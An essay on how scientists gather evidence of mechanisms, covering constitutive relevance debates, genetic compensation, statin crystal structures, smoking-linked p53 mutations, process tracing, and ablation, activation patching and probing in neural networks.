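Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, object that nobody can carry out the third step. To count as an intervention in Woodward's sense, a change to the whole must affect the part only through the whole.

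The behaviour of a whole can't change unless some of its parts change, although its parts can change without changing the behaviour of the whole. The average mark of a class works the same way. A teacher can raise the average only by raising at least one pupil's mark, so the teacher can't raise the average first and wait for this to raise the marks. But the teacher can raise one mark and lower another by the same amount without changing the average.

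Baumgartner and Gebharter use the example of the mimosa, a plant that folds its leaves when touched. The leaves fold because certain cells release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. Suppose someone touches the plant to intervene on the folding and see what happens to the cells. The touch could cause the folding, which then changes the cells; it could change the cells, which then causes the folding; or it could cause both by separate paths. The first two possibilities require the behaviour of a whole to cause the behaviour of its parts, or the reverse, which Craver rules out. In the third, the touch is not a clean intervention on the folding, because it reaches the cells by a path that doesn't go through the folding. Philosophers call such an intervention *fat-handed*, as when someone with thick fingers presses two keys at once.

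The same argument applies to every whole and all the parts on which its behaviour depends. If the third condition is necessary, as Baumgartner and Gebharter think, no part is ever constitutively relevant. Craver and colleagues reply that the criterion was meant only as a sufficient condition. But this doesn't help much, because if nothing can meet the condition, it can't be used to show that any part is constitutively relevant.

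One proposed solution is to relax the definition of an intervention. Woodward himself suggested in 2011 that an intervention be allowed to affect the outcome through variables on which its target depends non-causally, as the average mark depends on the pupils' marks. Touching the mimosa would then count as an intervention on the folding. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the relaxed definition also implies that the folding and the cells cause each other. They avoid this by requiring that at least one possible intervention on a cause changes it before its effect changes.

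If every experiment that changes the whole also changes the parts directly, this alone would explain why they change together, just as a drug can change two things that have no effect on each other. Baumgartner and Gebharter therefore ask whether the leaves can be folded without affecting the cells. If the folding and the changes in the cells were merely two effects of touch, someone should eventually find a way to do this. If every cause of folding that anyone finds also affects the cells, the best explanation is that what happens in the cells is part of what folding is. Romero's *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how parts and wholes are related without supposing that they cause each other.

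### Parts as steps between an input and an output

Craver and colleagues respond by redescribing what the whole does in these experiments as a process with an input and an output. For the worm, the input is a tap on the head and the output is its backward movement. For the rats, the input might be training and the output the time they later spend in the correct quarter of the pool. Experimenters train the rat, which is an ordinary intervention on an event at the beginning of the process, and never intervene on "the rat's remembering" as a whole.

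The three designs then become ordinary causal experiments. Disabling the part while providing the input tests whether the output depends on the part. Stimulating the part tests whether it can produce the output. Providing the input and recording from the part tests whether the input affects it. If all three succeed, Craver and colleagues conclude that the part lies *causally between* the input and the output, and they hold that constitutive relevance is nothing more than this. This view removes some worries about the criterion, because a tap on the head and a nerve impulse, for example, are distinct events.

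They also add a matching condition, because experiments on the same part may involve different activities. Brushing the worm's head with a hair makes a neuron fire faster, and firing much too fast can kill the neuron, but brushing never makes it fire fast enough to kill it. The activity that experimenters produce or prevent must therefore be of the same kind as the activity they record when the animal behaves normally, and the two ranges must overlap. This condition matters for LTP, which researchers first produced with artificial bursts of pulses. The dark chamber experiment addresses it, since Oxford University Press reports that learning changed the synapses in ways similar in kind and size to LTP.

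Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that Craver and colleagues have given up what made the original criterion interesting. If a constituent is a step on a causal path, explaining something by its constituents is explaining it by its causes. Because the new criterion is only a sufficient condition, it can't show that something is not a constituent, so it can't rule out the extra blood flow in an active brain, which Craver ruled out in 2007.

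They also argue that all the experiments can succeed even if the input never affects the output through the part. An invented rat can illustrate their abstract example. Suppose training always activates some other part of the rat's brain, and the rest depends on background conditions, such as the rat's age or stress.

| Condition | When the synapse is strong | When the rat finds the place |
|---|---|---|
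| 1 | Always, trained or not | If the other part is active and the synapse is strong |
| 2 | Only if an experimenter strengthens it | If the synapse is strong |
| 3 | After training | If the other part is active |

In condition 1, researchers train a rat and weaken the synapse, and the rat can't find the place. In condition 2, they strengthen the synapse of an untrained rat, and it finds the place. In condition 3, they train a rat, the synapse becomes strong, and the rat finds the place. The synapse is strong in the same way in conditions 2 and 3, so the matching condition is met too. But training never affects the rat's behavior through the synapse, because in conditions 1 and 2 training doesn't change the synapse, and in condition 3 the synapse doesn't affect what the rat does.

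Running all three experiments under any one of these conditions would have exposed the mistake. In condition 1, strengthening the synapse of an untrained rat has no effect. Training has no effect in condition 2, and neither does weakening the synapse in condition 3. So the example damages the criterion's wording more than the idea behind it. The example still matters in practice, because laboratories often test the same part under different conditions, such as in a slice of tissue, an anaesthetised animal and a swimming animal.

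Passive parts cause another difficulty. Craver and colleagues mention the bottom bracket of a bicycle, which holds the spindle between the pedals in place. Without it, pedalling gets the rider nowhere, so they count it as a component. But pedalling doesn't change the bracket, and no one can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. Baumgartner and Casini reply that something the input doesn't affect can't lie on the causal path between the input and the output. Counting stable background conditions as components would also make gravity a component.

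Baumgartner and Casini prefer their own theory, No De-Coupling. On this theory, the constituents of a phenomenon belong to a smallest possible set of its parts such that every cause of the phenomenon also changes at least one member of the set, however many causes researchers go on to examine. The theory can rule things out as constituents, and it distinguishes constitution from causation. But it excludes the bicycle's bracket, which most mechanics would call a part of how the bicycle works.

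### When disabling a part changes nothing

Each of a person's two kidneys can regulate the concentration of the blood on its own. Craver and colleagues point out that removing one kidney usually makes no detectable difference to this concentration unless the body is under strain. The removed kidney had still been helping to regulate it. On the No De-Coupling theory, both kidneys are constituents because each belongs to some smallest set, though perhaps not the same one.

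An organism can also change in response to the damage. Rossi and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, a study of the zebrafish gene egfl7, which carries the instructions for a protein in the material around the cells that line blood vessels. Researchers commonly disable such a gene in one of two ways. A *knockout* changes the gene itself, so that the fish inherits a broken copy. A *knockdown* leaves the gene alone but interferes with its use, for instance with an injected short synthetic strand that stops cells from making the protein. Fish with the knockdown had severe blood vessel defects, but fish with the knockout had no obvious defects.

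Rossi and colleagues tested whether the injected strands had harmed the fish in some other way. They injected the strands into fish that already had the broken gene, and these fish were less sensitive than their normal siblings. Damage unrelated to the protein should have affected both groups equally, so the defects seemed to come mostly from losing the protein. The researchers then compared the proteins and active genes in knockout and knockdown fish. Some genes, including genes for other proteins in the same material, were more active in the knockout fish but not in the knockdown fish. When the researchers supplied the products of some of these genes to knockdown fish, the vessels developed better. These other proteins had probably made up for the missing one in the knockout fish.

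Someone who had only the knockout fish might well have concluded that the protein does nothing for blood vessels. They would have been wrong to assume that the mutation affected the vessels only through the protein. The knockdown also reduced the protein but did not raise the activity of the other genes, so losing the protein is apparently not enough to raise it. The mutation therefore affected the vessels by two paths, one harmful and one protective, which roughly cancelled out. The paths in the linear model also cancel out, but here the protective path exists only because someone interfered with the system.

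A part isn't necessarily idle just because disabling it leaves the whole unchanged. Researchers who ablate components of neural networks face the same problem. Disabling several parts at once can reveal redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. With 20 parts there are 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three. Compensation is harder to detect this way, because the parts that take over may not have been doing the job beforehand. It helps to disable the part in different ways, or to disable it suddenly and measure the result before the organism adjusts.

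### Whether contributing differs from causing

If Craver and colleagues are right, evidence that a part contributes to a whole is evidence that an input affects the part and that the part affects an output. Critics of the distinction say the same about evidence of mechanisms, so their reductive argument needs no exception for parts and wholes. Craver and colleagues think productive continuity is central to every mechanism. But they say that the results of manipulation are evidence for this continuity and don't constitute it, so their view about production gives them no separate kind of evidence.

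Baumgartner and Casini's view draws more of a distinction between evidence for causation and evidence for constitution. A single successful intervention can support a causal claim, whereas the claim that the cells constitute the folding of the mimosa gains support from many failures to fold the leaves without affecting the cells. Both inferences still rest on changing things and observing what else changes. Baumgartner and Gebharter describe causation and constitution as two difference-making relations. Philosophers can therefore treat constitution as a separate relation without needing a separate kind of evidence for it.

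Experiments still differ in which question they answer. Comparing trained rats with untrained ones shows how much training improves their memory of a place, but nothing about the hippocampus. Blocking NMDA receptors shows that performance depends on them in these conditions, but not that training changes synapses. Dragulinescu compares population studies to looking at a black box from the outside and studies of mechanisms to looking inside it, and he thinks that both concern the same causal relations. The comparison fits these experiments well. Researchers using Craver's designs look inside the box, but they still have to change something there and observe the effects.

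Researchers also need to know what is inside the system they are studying. Baumgartner and Casini's theory requires constituents to be parts of the phenomenon, and they assume that researchers can tell which things are parts. Craver and colleagues drop that requirement but allow structural facts as evidence, for example that two components lie on opposite sides of a membrane or that two neurons have no synapse between them. Anatomists usually learn such facts by looking, without disabling or stimulating anything.

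## Direct observation of structures and single cases

Direct observations of structure are the best candidates for mechanistic evidence that is not also difference-making evidence. For example, an anatomist can find that no nerve connects two muscles without comparing animals with and without some feature. Studies of a single event are another candidate, because nobody can rerun the event with the cause removed. In both kinds of study, researchers tend to describe partly inferred findings as observations.

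### A statin in its pocket

In the 1970s biochemists found that statins compete with HMG-CoA, the molecule acted on by the liver enzyme they inhibit, but not with NADPH, which the reaction also needs. This suggested that a statin binds in the pocket for HMG-CoA. But only part of the drug resembles HMG-CoA, and the rest is bulky. In the enzyme structures that researchers had already worked out, the neighbouring part of the pocket was too narrow to hold it.

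Istvan and Deisenhofer (2001), in *Structural Mechanism for Statin Inhibition of HMG-CoA Reductase*, used X-ray crystallography to determine where statins bind to the enzyme. They crystallized the working part of the human enzyme with each of six statins and passed X-rays through the crystals. The atoms scatter the rays in a pattern from which a computer can calculate a map of the electrons, and researchers then fit a model of the molecules to the map. In each case the drug lay in the pocket that normally holds part of HMG-CoA, and the site for NADPH was free.

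The bulky part fits because the end of the protein chain moves out of the way. When the enzyme binds its normal substrate, the last 28 amino acids fold over the substrate and help form the narrow pocket. In the statin crystals these amino acids are missing from the map, which usually means they have no fixed position. Without them there is a shallow groove, where the bulky part of the drug lies. Someone reasoning only from the earlier structure would have concluded that statins could not bind this way.

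Even the drug's position is partly an interpretation, because a researcher who expects to find a drug in a blurry map may fit one to it. To check for this, Istvan and Deisenhofer left atorvastatin and the atoms around it out of the model and recalculated the map, and the drug's density still appeared. It takes only a short inference to conclude that the drug keeps HMG-CoA out, since two molecules cannot occupy the same space. The crystal shows nothing about whether patients have fewer heart attacks. Istvan and Deisenhofer mention that statins also seem to affect blood vessels, bone and inflammation, and a crystal cannot show which of these effects protects the heart.

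The drug could be found in the pocket without comparing enzymes with and without it, but the claim that the end of the chain moves rests on comparing crystals that contain a statin with crystals that contain the substrate. Istvan and Deisenhofer think that statins exploit flexibility the enzyme already had. They base this on comparisons too, since the same stretch is partly disordered when the enzyme holds HMG-CoA alone, and a similar region of a bacterial enzyme is disordered when no substrate is present.

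Ordinary experiments could have replaced some of this evidence. Researchers could alter the amino acids of the pocket one at a time and measure how tightly statins still bind. But altering one part of a protein can distort another, so the results would point to the pocket without establishing the drug's position. The competition experiments had a similar limit, since they were correct but the mechanism was still unresolved 25 years later. Knowing a structure has the opposite limit, because it doesn't show how much each part matters to the outcome. Someone who reads a neural network's weights without running it has the same problem.

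### Damage and mutation in one gene

Cigarette smoke contains benzo[a]pyrene, which the body turns into a reactive compound that attaches to DNA, mostly at the letter G. When a cell copies DNA with such an attachment, called an *adduct*, it may put a T where the G belongs. About 60 per cent of lung cancers have mutations in the p53 gene. These mutations cluster at a few codons (groups of three letters that each specify one amino acid), especially 157, 248 and 273.

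Denissenko, Pao and colleagues (1996), in *Preferential Formation of Benzo[a]pyrene Adducts at Lung Cancer Mutational Hotspots in P53*, treated human cells with the reactive compound for 30 minutes and gave control cells only the solvent. They used enzymes that cut DNA next to adducts and located the cuts. Adducts formed strongly at the Gs in codons 157, 248 and 273, in both a standard laboratory cell line and cells from the lining of the human airway.

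The researchers therefore had a map of the damage in cultured cells and a map of the mutations in tumours, and the two matched at the three main sites. They inferred that adducts of this kind had produced the mutations in the tumours, but nobody had observed this happening. The first map came from an experiment with controls, so the study did include comparisons, but it did not compare smokers with non-smokers, and the mutation map excluded non-smokers' tumours.

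The match between adducts and mutations is imperfect. Codon 179 often mutates in lung tumours but attracts few adducts. Denissenko and colleagues explain that the codon has no G on the strand where cells repair damage slowly, and they attribute its mutations to some other component of smoke. Codon 267 attracts many adducts but rarely appears among the mutations. The adduct there sits on the codon's third letter, where a change would not alter the protein.

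The explanation for codon 267 is convincing, but it counts against part of Denissenko and colleagues' conclusion. On the usual account, the hotspots result from selection, since mutations can occur anywhere in the gene but tumours grow from cells in which the mutation disables the protein. Denissenko and colleagues conclude that the position of the adducts, rather than selection, shapes the pattern in lung cancer. But if harmless mutations at codon 267 do not show up in tumours, selection shapes the pattern too.

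Codons 248 and 273 are also hotspots in many cancers that have little to do with smoking. Nearly all the strong adduct sites, including these, lie where a C precedes a G, and DNA tends to mutate at such places even without a carcinogen. So a match at these two codons might have arisen without tobacco damage. Codon 157 is better evidence, because it is a hotspot only in lung cancer.

### A rebellion

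Political scientists use *process tracing* to find out how a particular event came about. They search documents, interviews and records for the traces that each step of a proposed mechanism would have left. A standard example, which Ghiara describes, is Elisabeth Wood's 2003 study of why peasants joined the rebels in El Salvador's civil war. Wood interviewed peasants and held map-drawing workshops. She also interviewed landlords, military officers and officials who had opposed the peasants, and analysed election results, a household survey and records of changes in land ownership.

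Wood observed what people said and drew and what the records contained, but she had to infer why the peasants had joined the rebellion. She attributed their decisions to a mixture of personal, historical and political factors that interacted differently from place to place, and argued more generally that repression and a sense of agency can draw people into rebellion. People who once took up arms may misremember or embellish their motives. It helps to interview opponents such as landlords, whose reasons for giving an inaccurate account are different.

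Some testimony contains a claim about difference-making. Ghiara also describes a study in which the sociologists Garip and Asad interviewed people in 120 Mexican households about migration to the United States. One woman said that her husband's cousins had promised to travel with him but didn't, and that he left because her sisters then agreed to take him along. She was telling the interviewers what had made the difference, although they had not compared her husband with anyone.

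### How much one trace is worth

An invented case shows how a single trace can support a causal claim. Soldiers kill several people in a village, and many of its young men later join the rebels. A historian wants to know whether the killings led them to join. The rebels were promising land to recruits all over the region, so before looking at any documents she puts the odds that the killings led the men to join at only 1 to 4, a probability of 20 per cent. Then she finds a rebel recruiter's notebook from the time, in which most of the men from the village give the killings as their reason. She thinks the probability of finding such entries is 0.8 if the killings led the men to join and 0.05 if they joined for some other reason.

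By Bayes' theorem, she should multiply her odds by the ratio of these two probabilities, the *likelihood ratio*:

1/4 × (0.8 / 0.05) = 1/4 × 16 = 4.

The odds are now 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. If she had found a complete notebook without any such entries, the ratio would have been 0.2 / 0.95, or about 0.21, and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 19.

How far a piece of evidence shifts the odds between two explanations depends only on the ratio of its probabilities under each. Evidence that the men carried rifles would be very probable if the killings had driven them to join, but equally probable if they had joined for land, so it would leave the odds at 1 to 4. A notebook from a second recruiter with the same entries could multiply the odds by 16 again, to 64 to 1, but only if the recruits had not agreed on a story beforehand.

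This calculation does not compare villages where soldiers killed people with villages where they did not. The statin crystals can be analyzed the same way. A clear image of the drug in the pocket is very probable if the drug binds there and very improbable if it binds elsewhere, so the likelihood ratio is very large.

### Where the probabilities come from

Critics of the distinction will ask how the historian arrived at 0.8 and 0.05. She must know something about how recruits talk to recruiters and how often people who want land claim to want revenge. She can only have learned this from other cases, including people who had lost someone to a killing and people who had not. On this view, the notebook is evidence only because of earlier comparisons and interventions.

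In the p53 case, researchers can estimate the probabilities, and they do so by comparing tumours, which supports the critics. *Mechanisms of genotoxin-induced transcription and hypermutation in p53* counts the mutations at codons 248 and 273 in which a G had changed to another letter. In lung tumours, 69 of 124 (56 per cent) were changes to T, which benzo[a]pyrene tends to produce. Subtracting the lung tumours from the totals for all cancers gives 84 of 923 (9 per cent) for the other cancers, so the share of changes to T is about six times as high in lung tumours. *Tobacco smoke carcinogens, DNA damage and p53 mutations in smoking-associated cancers* reports that mutations at these codons are almost always changes to A in cancers unrelated to tobacco.

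This comparison is between organs, and lungs differ from other organs in more than exposure to smoke. *p53 mutations in non-small-cell lung cancers* compares smokers and non-smokers among lung cancer patients. Changes from G to T were more common in the smokers, with an odds ratio of 5.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 1.77 to 16.12). The interval is wide because the numbers were small. An odds ratio above 1 is larger than the ratio of the mutation's probabilities in the two groups, so the likelihood ratio for smoking is below 5.35. Such a mutation is modest evidence that a particular patient smoked, and weaker evidence that smoking caused the tumour.

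The other probability, that a match will appear if the carcinogen causes the mutations, is well below 1. Where people eat a lot of aflatoxin, a mould poison, liver tumours commonly have a p53 mutation at codon 249. But *The p53 codon 249 mutational hotspot in hepatocellular carcinoma* reports that this hotspot is unrelated to where aflatoxin adducts form or how long they last. If aflatoxin does cause those cancers, a carcinogen can cause cancer without producing the match that Denissenko and colleagues found in lung cancer.

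Later studies have strengthened the lung evidence by comparing much more of the DNA. Jiang, Mingard and colleagues (2023), in *Quantification and Mapping of Alkylation in the Human Genome*, mapped the adducts across the whole genome of a human lung cell line. The adducts gathered at combinations of neighbouring letters that closely resembled the mutation pattern in smokers' lung cancers. A match across a genome is much less likely to be a coincidence than a match at three codons. Morledge-Hampton, Lindberg and colleagues (2026), in *Altered benzo[a]pyrene adduct formation in nucleosomes establishes distinct mutational patterns*, find that fewer adducts form where DNA is wrapped around its packing proteins, whereas Denissenko and colleagues had seen almost no difference between packed and bare DNA within p53.

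Two doubts remain about what the match shows. *Base damage, local sequence context and TP53 mutation hotspots* points out that benzo[a]pyrene is also present in exhaust fumes, and cites a finding that smoking roughly doubles its concentration in the lungs. The trace is therefore stronger evidence for the chemical than for cigarettes. *Mechanisms of genotoxin-induced transcription and hypermutation in p53*, the source of the counts above, denies that G-to-T damage explains lung cancer. It proposes that mild damage triggers a stress response that makes p53 more prone to mutate, so carcinogens would still start the process, but by another route.

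### Background knowledge on both sides

Even if the critics are right that all such probabilities come from earlier comparisons, the new observation need not be a comparison too. The historian learns from the notebook what the recruits in this village said, which she could not have learned from any number of studies of other villages. She uses those studies to judge how much weight the entries deserve.

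Statistical studies also depend on background knowledge. Researchers in a statin trial count heart attacks, which doctors diagnose case by case from traces such as chest pain, changes in the heart's electrical activity and proteins that dying muscle releases into the blood. If reading a trace counted as a comparison because it relies on past comparisons, the trial would count as a collection of single-case observations because it relies on diagnoses. It makes more sense to classify a study by what its researchers did.

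Some of the background knowledge used in statistical work is causal. Ghiara notes that background information is vital for identifying confounders. Researchers who compare statin users with other people, for instance, have to know which cholesterol readings are confounders. A cohort study may depend on as much causal knowledge as the historian's work does.

A randomised trial could show that a drug prevents heart attacks even if nobody has any idea how, but people looking for traces of a mechanism need some idea of what it would leave behind. The critics also have a point that the historian's figure of 0.05 is a judgement about what the notebook would have contained if the killings had not led the men to join, so the inference needs a claim about what would have been different. When people draw a conclusion from a trace, they apply what they have learned about difference-making to a case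 where they cannot make the comparison, and observing traces probably cannot replace that learning. The statin crystal may be an exception, because the inference that one molecule keeps another out relies on the fact that two things cannot be in the same place at once, and it is hard to say which comparisons, if any, taught us that.

### Whether process tracing gives its own kind of evidence

Some political scientists, such as Beach and Pedersen, want process tracing to uncover the production that they think a bare sequence of events leaves out. But Bennett and Checkel call the processes it uncovers "ultimately unobservable". If they are right, researchers see only the traces of these processes and infer production the same way they infer any other cause.

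Beach and Pedersen allow statistical evidence in process tracing. For example, to test whether racial discrimination affects hiring, a researcher could check whether the pattern of employment is what that mechanism would produce. Ghiara thinks this fits her view that either qualitative or quantitative methods can supply evidence of a mechanism. Shan and Williamson agree, and think their Evidential Pluralism fits well with process tracing, as long as researchers also assess association studies where they exist.

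Runhardt (2022) disagrees about the association studies. She discusses a method for rare events, such as cease-fires and transitions to democracy, in which researchers examine every relevant case and add a statistical analysis. She argues that the general causal claims they seek differ crucially from the average effect that statistics estimate, and that only mechanistic evidence can support those claims. Combining mechanistic and statistical evidence may then be inappropriate. Shan and Williamson think the same method fits their view. Runhardt identifies mechanistic evidence with individual case studies, which fails as a general definition, but her argument about the causal claims does not depend on it.

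Ghiara discusses the political scientist Michael Ross's work on civil wars. Countries that depend on exporting natural resources have more civil wars, but a weak rule of law might cause both the dependence and the wars. Ross searched thirteen civil wars for seven mechanisms that others had proposed. He found five of them, along with four that nobody had foreseen, such as foreign powers intervening to help the rebels. These findings would be surprising if the rule of law fully explained the correlation. But because Ross studied only wars that happened, his cases can't reveal wars that resource wealth prevented, perhaps by paying for public services. They can show that resource wealth contributed to these thirteen wars, but not that it makes war more likely overall.

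Runhardt is right that these are different claims, but statistics can still bear on the claim about particular wars. Suppose that 20 of every 100 resource-rich countries have a civil war, compared with 10 of every 100 similar countries without that wealth, and that nothing confounds the comparison. At most about 10 of the 20 wars would have happened anyway, so resource wealth made the difference in at least about half of them. A historian who knows nothing else about one of these wars can start with at least about even odds that resource wealth made the difference, and then look for traces.

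If resource wealth starts ten wars and prevents ten others, the two groups of countries have equally many wars, and the comparison gives no such minimum. To find out that resource wealth had started any wars, researchers would have to divide the countries into groups that respond differently, or look for traces in each country. Because civil wars are rare, there are seldom enough countries to divide.

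## What ablation and activation patching measure in a neural network

Researchers can run an artificial neural network on the same input as often as they like, change one part, and see what happens to the output. Such experiments are the main tools of mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to work out how trained networks produce their outputs. Each experiment consists of changing one thing and measuring another, although the field's name might lead readers to expect evidence of mechanisms.

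### The parts of a network

A language model takes in a text, the *prompt*, as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It processes them in a series of steps called *layers*. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds something to these lists, which are together called the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model gives each token that could come next a score called a *logit*, and a higher logit means a higher probability. The numbers that the model computes for a particular prompt are its *activations*. They change with the prompt, whereas the weights used to compute them stay fixed after training.

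An *attention head* is a part of a layer that carries information from one token to another, for example from a name at the start of a sentence to the last word. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that researchers still use because it is small and well studied, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. In the terms used for drugs and diseases, the prompt is A, the output is B, and the activation of a head or other component is D.

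### Overwriting an activation

*Ablation* and *activation patching* follow the same procedure:

1. Run the network on a prompt Y and record the output.
2. Run it on Y again, but overwrite one component's activation with another value, and let the network compute everything after that point as usual.
3. Compare the two outputs.

The methods differ in the value that researchers put in.

| Method | Replacement value | What the change in output measures |
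|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | The effect of everything the component adds on Y |
| Mean ablation | The component's average over many prompts | The effect of whatever is unusual about its activation on Y |
| Resampled ablation | Its activation on a prompt drawn at random | The same, but with a value that the network really produces |
| Activation patching | Its activation on a chosen prompt X | The effect of the difference between X and Y that passes through the component |

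Researchers also have to choose how to measure the output. Suppose the prompt is "Anna and Ben went to the shop. Ben gave a book to". The next word should be "Anna", and a common measure is the *logit difference*, the logit of "Anna" minus the logit of "Ben". A component that raises both logits equally doesn't affect it. Two patches that lower the logit difference by the same amount can have very different effects on the probability of "Anna". If only the two names are possible, a patch that lowers the logit difference from 8 to 5 lowers the probability from 99.97 to 99.3 per cent, while one that lowers it from 2 to −1 lowers the probability from 88 to 27 per cent.

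The choice of X matters even more. One could swap the names in the prompt, so that the answer becomes "Ben", or use three different names, so that Carl gives the book and no name occurs twice. Heads that detect a repeated name behave much the same on the original and swapped prompts, so patching from the swapped prompt hardly changes anything. With three names they have nothing to detect, and patching reveals them. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied this task in GPT-2 small, where earlier researchers had identified a circuit of 26 heads, four of which help to detect the repetition. Patching from prompts with three names ranks one of these four second among all 144 heads, but with swapped names all four would fall outside the top 26.

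### A worked example

Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, worked out exactly when ablation and patching disagree in a simplified network where each component adds its own term to the output and no component affects any other. Suppose one component adds b × a(x) on prompt x, where a(x) is its activation and b is a fixed weight. Replacing a(Y) with a value r changes the output on Y by b(r − a(Y)). Activation patching sets r to a(X), so the change is b(a(X) − a(Y)). Zero ablation sets r to 0, so the change is −b a(Y). With b = 2, two components might behave as follows.

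| Component | a(X) | a(Y) | Patching from X into Y | Zero ablation on Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 3 | 3 | 2 × (3 − 3) = 0 | −2 × 3 = −6 |
| Active only on X | 1 | 0 | 2 × (1 − 0) = +2 | −2 × 0 = 0 |

Both results are correct for both components. The always active component adds 6 to the output on every prompt, so the output on Y depends on it heavily, but it contributes nothing to the difference between the outputs on X and Y. Mean ablation would usually miss this component too, since its average is probably close to 3. The other component adds nothing on Y, so ablating it there doesn't reveal it, but it accounts for part of the difference between the two outputs.

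Khemais also constructed a case in which every component looks decisive under patching but dispensable under ablation. The network answers yes if its total score is positive and no if it is negative. Its score is the sum of two components with b = 1, each adding 1 on X and −0.5 on Y, so the total is 2 on X and −1 on Y. Patching either component from X into Y raises the score on Y by 1.5, to 0.5, which changes the answer to yes. Ablating either component on Y raises the score by 0.5, to −0.5, so the answer remains no.

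This also happened in a network that Khemais trained on an artificial look-up task. Patching a single component changed the network's answer in 85 per cent of cases, and the median patch moved the output 1.043 times the distance to its value on the other prompt (over 20 pairs). Yet after Khemais ablated the same component, the network still answered 57 per cent of the relevant prompts correctly.

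The methods give different results because of the replacement value. Khemais ablated components by editing the network's weights, whereas patching changes activations during a single run, but this doesn't explain the difference in results. Khemais proved that, for a single component, deleting part of its output through the weights is equivalent to deleting the same part during the run. In the trained networks, the two typically differed by about a millionth of a logit, on scores of several logits, which is rounding error.

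### Running the patch in both directions

Real networks don't simply add up the effects of their components, because later layers respond to the outputs of earlier ones. The equations for mediation analysis describe this well. They include a term that nobody could observe in a drug trial. In a network, this term is the output on one prompt when a component has the activation it would have had on another prompt, and activation patching computes it.

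Call the original prompt 1 and the altered prompt 0, and let B(a, d) be the output when the prompt is a and the component's activation is d. Researchers can patch in either direction:

noising = B(1, D(1)) − B(1, D(0))

denoising = B(0, D(1)) − B(0, D(0)).

Noising runs the original prompt, inserts the activation from the altered prompt, and measures how much of the output is lost. This loss is the indirect effect as defined for drugs. Denoising runs the altered prompt, inserts the original activation, and measures how much of the output is recovered. In Khemais's simplified network the two measurements are equal, because the effect of the component's activation does not depend on the rest of the network.

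Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that denoising and noising can give very different results in GPT-2 small. One head that helps to produce the correct name raised the logit difference by 2.575 under denoising, the largest effect of any head. Under noising its effect was only 0.294, which ranked twelfth. So its activation has a much larger effect when the rest of the network is processing the altered prompt than when it is processing the original. The heads that detect repeated names show the opposite pattern. They have almost no effect under denoising because their contribution depends on other heads that don't behave as usual on the altered prompt.

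The two directions give similar results when the prompts are very similar. In a task where the prompts differ only in whether one word is singular or plural, the two rankings of the heads in GPT-2 small were almost identical, with a rank correlation of 0.996. For the task with the names, in the larger GPT-2 medium, the correlation was 0.15. A report of a head's effect is therefore incomplete without the direction of the patch, which can change the conclusion.

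### A patching study of conflicting code comments

Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, used patching to study what language models do when a program's comments or names disagree with its code. They wrote three versions of each of 45 short Python programs. In one version everything agreed. In another they changed a word in a name or comment, for example "even" to "odd", and in the third they changed the code instead. They gave the changed versions the same number of tokens so that each position in one prompt corresponded to a position in the other. They then asked four openly available models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to predict each program's output.

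Depending on the model, the models were right on 73 to 89 per cent of the programs when everything agreed and 33 to 64 per cent when there was a conflict. Many of the wrong answers in the conflict cases followed the misleading word. This part of the study did not require access to the networks' internals.

For the patching, Abdelsalam and colleagues took the residual stream at one token and one layer from one version of a program and inserted it into the run on the other version. They repeated this for each layer and for each token from the first difference onwards. With 45 programs, two kinds of conflict, four models and two directions, this made 720 sets of runs. They scored each patch by its *recovery*:

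recovery = (m(patched) − m(Y)) / (m(X) − m(Y)),

where m is the logit of one candidate answer minus the logit of the other, Y is the prompt the model is running on and X is the prompt the activation came from. A recovery of 0 means that the patch did nothing, and 1 means that it moved the output all the way to where it would have been on X.

The median recovery was 1.01 at the changed word, where it peaked around layer 2, and 1.00 at the last token, where it peaked around layers 23 to 26. Between these, some other tokens had a recovery of at least 0.3, the threshold Abdelsalam and colleagues set. One example was the "0" in a program's code that tests whether a number is even. The mean number of such tokens per set of runs was 3.67, and the median was one. Their median recovery was 0.52, and it peaked around layers 10 and 11.

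The figures close to 1 are less informative than they look. When two prompts differ in a single word, replacing the network's whole representation of that word before the first layer is equivalent to giving it the other prompt, so the recovery has to be 1. The same holds for the last token after the last layer, since the model computes its answer from there. The discovery is that the intermediate tokens matter, which the design did not guarantee. The threshold and the choice of the best layer for each token both push the figure of 0.52 for these tokens upwards, though Abdelsalam and colleagues report that the pattern held with thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5. They patched the whole residual stream at each position, so the results locate the information without identifying the heads that put it there.

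### What a probe adds

Researchers can also study activations without changing them. A *probe* is a small model, often a linear one, trained to predict some property of the input from the activations at one place in the network. If the probe succeeds, the property is *decodable* there. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, points out that high accuracy doesn't show that the network depends on the information, which may be left over from earlier processing.

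Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, compared probes with patching in one network that counts objects in images. The network divides each image into patches and takes its answer from an additional summary token. In the final layers, a probe could read the total number of objects from an image patch containing an object with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but patching the activations there no longer changed the network's answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly from these image patches, yet inserting the activations of one from an image with two objects into the run on an image with one object changed the answer from 1 to 2. The summary token held a decodable count by the middle layers, but patching it had the expected effect only in the final ones. Huang and Chang suggest that later layers are still adding information to it. They tested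 20 pairs of images in a single network, so the layers where this happens may well differ in other networks, but one network is enough to show that probes and patching can give different results.

The count influences the activations, since Huang and Chang made the images and chose how many objects each one contained, but the probe doesn't show whether the activations influence the answer. Blood markers in studies of pollution have the same limitation. In networks, researchers can test whether the activations influence the answer by intervening on them. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split activations into many features and ablated groups of them. Ablating the features that mattered to both the probe and the network's output changed the network's answers much more often than ablating features that mattered only to the probe, or the same number of random features. A probe can therefore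 point to useful places to intervene, although its accuracy doesn't show which of its features the network uses.

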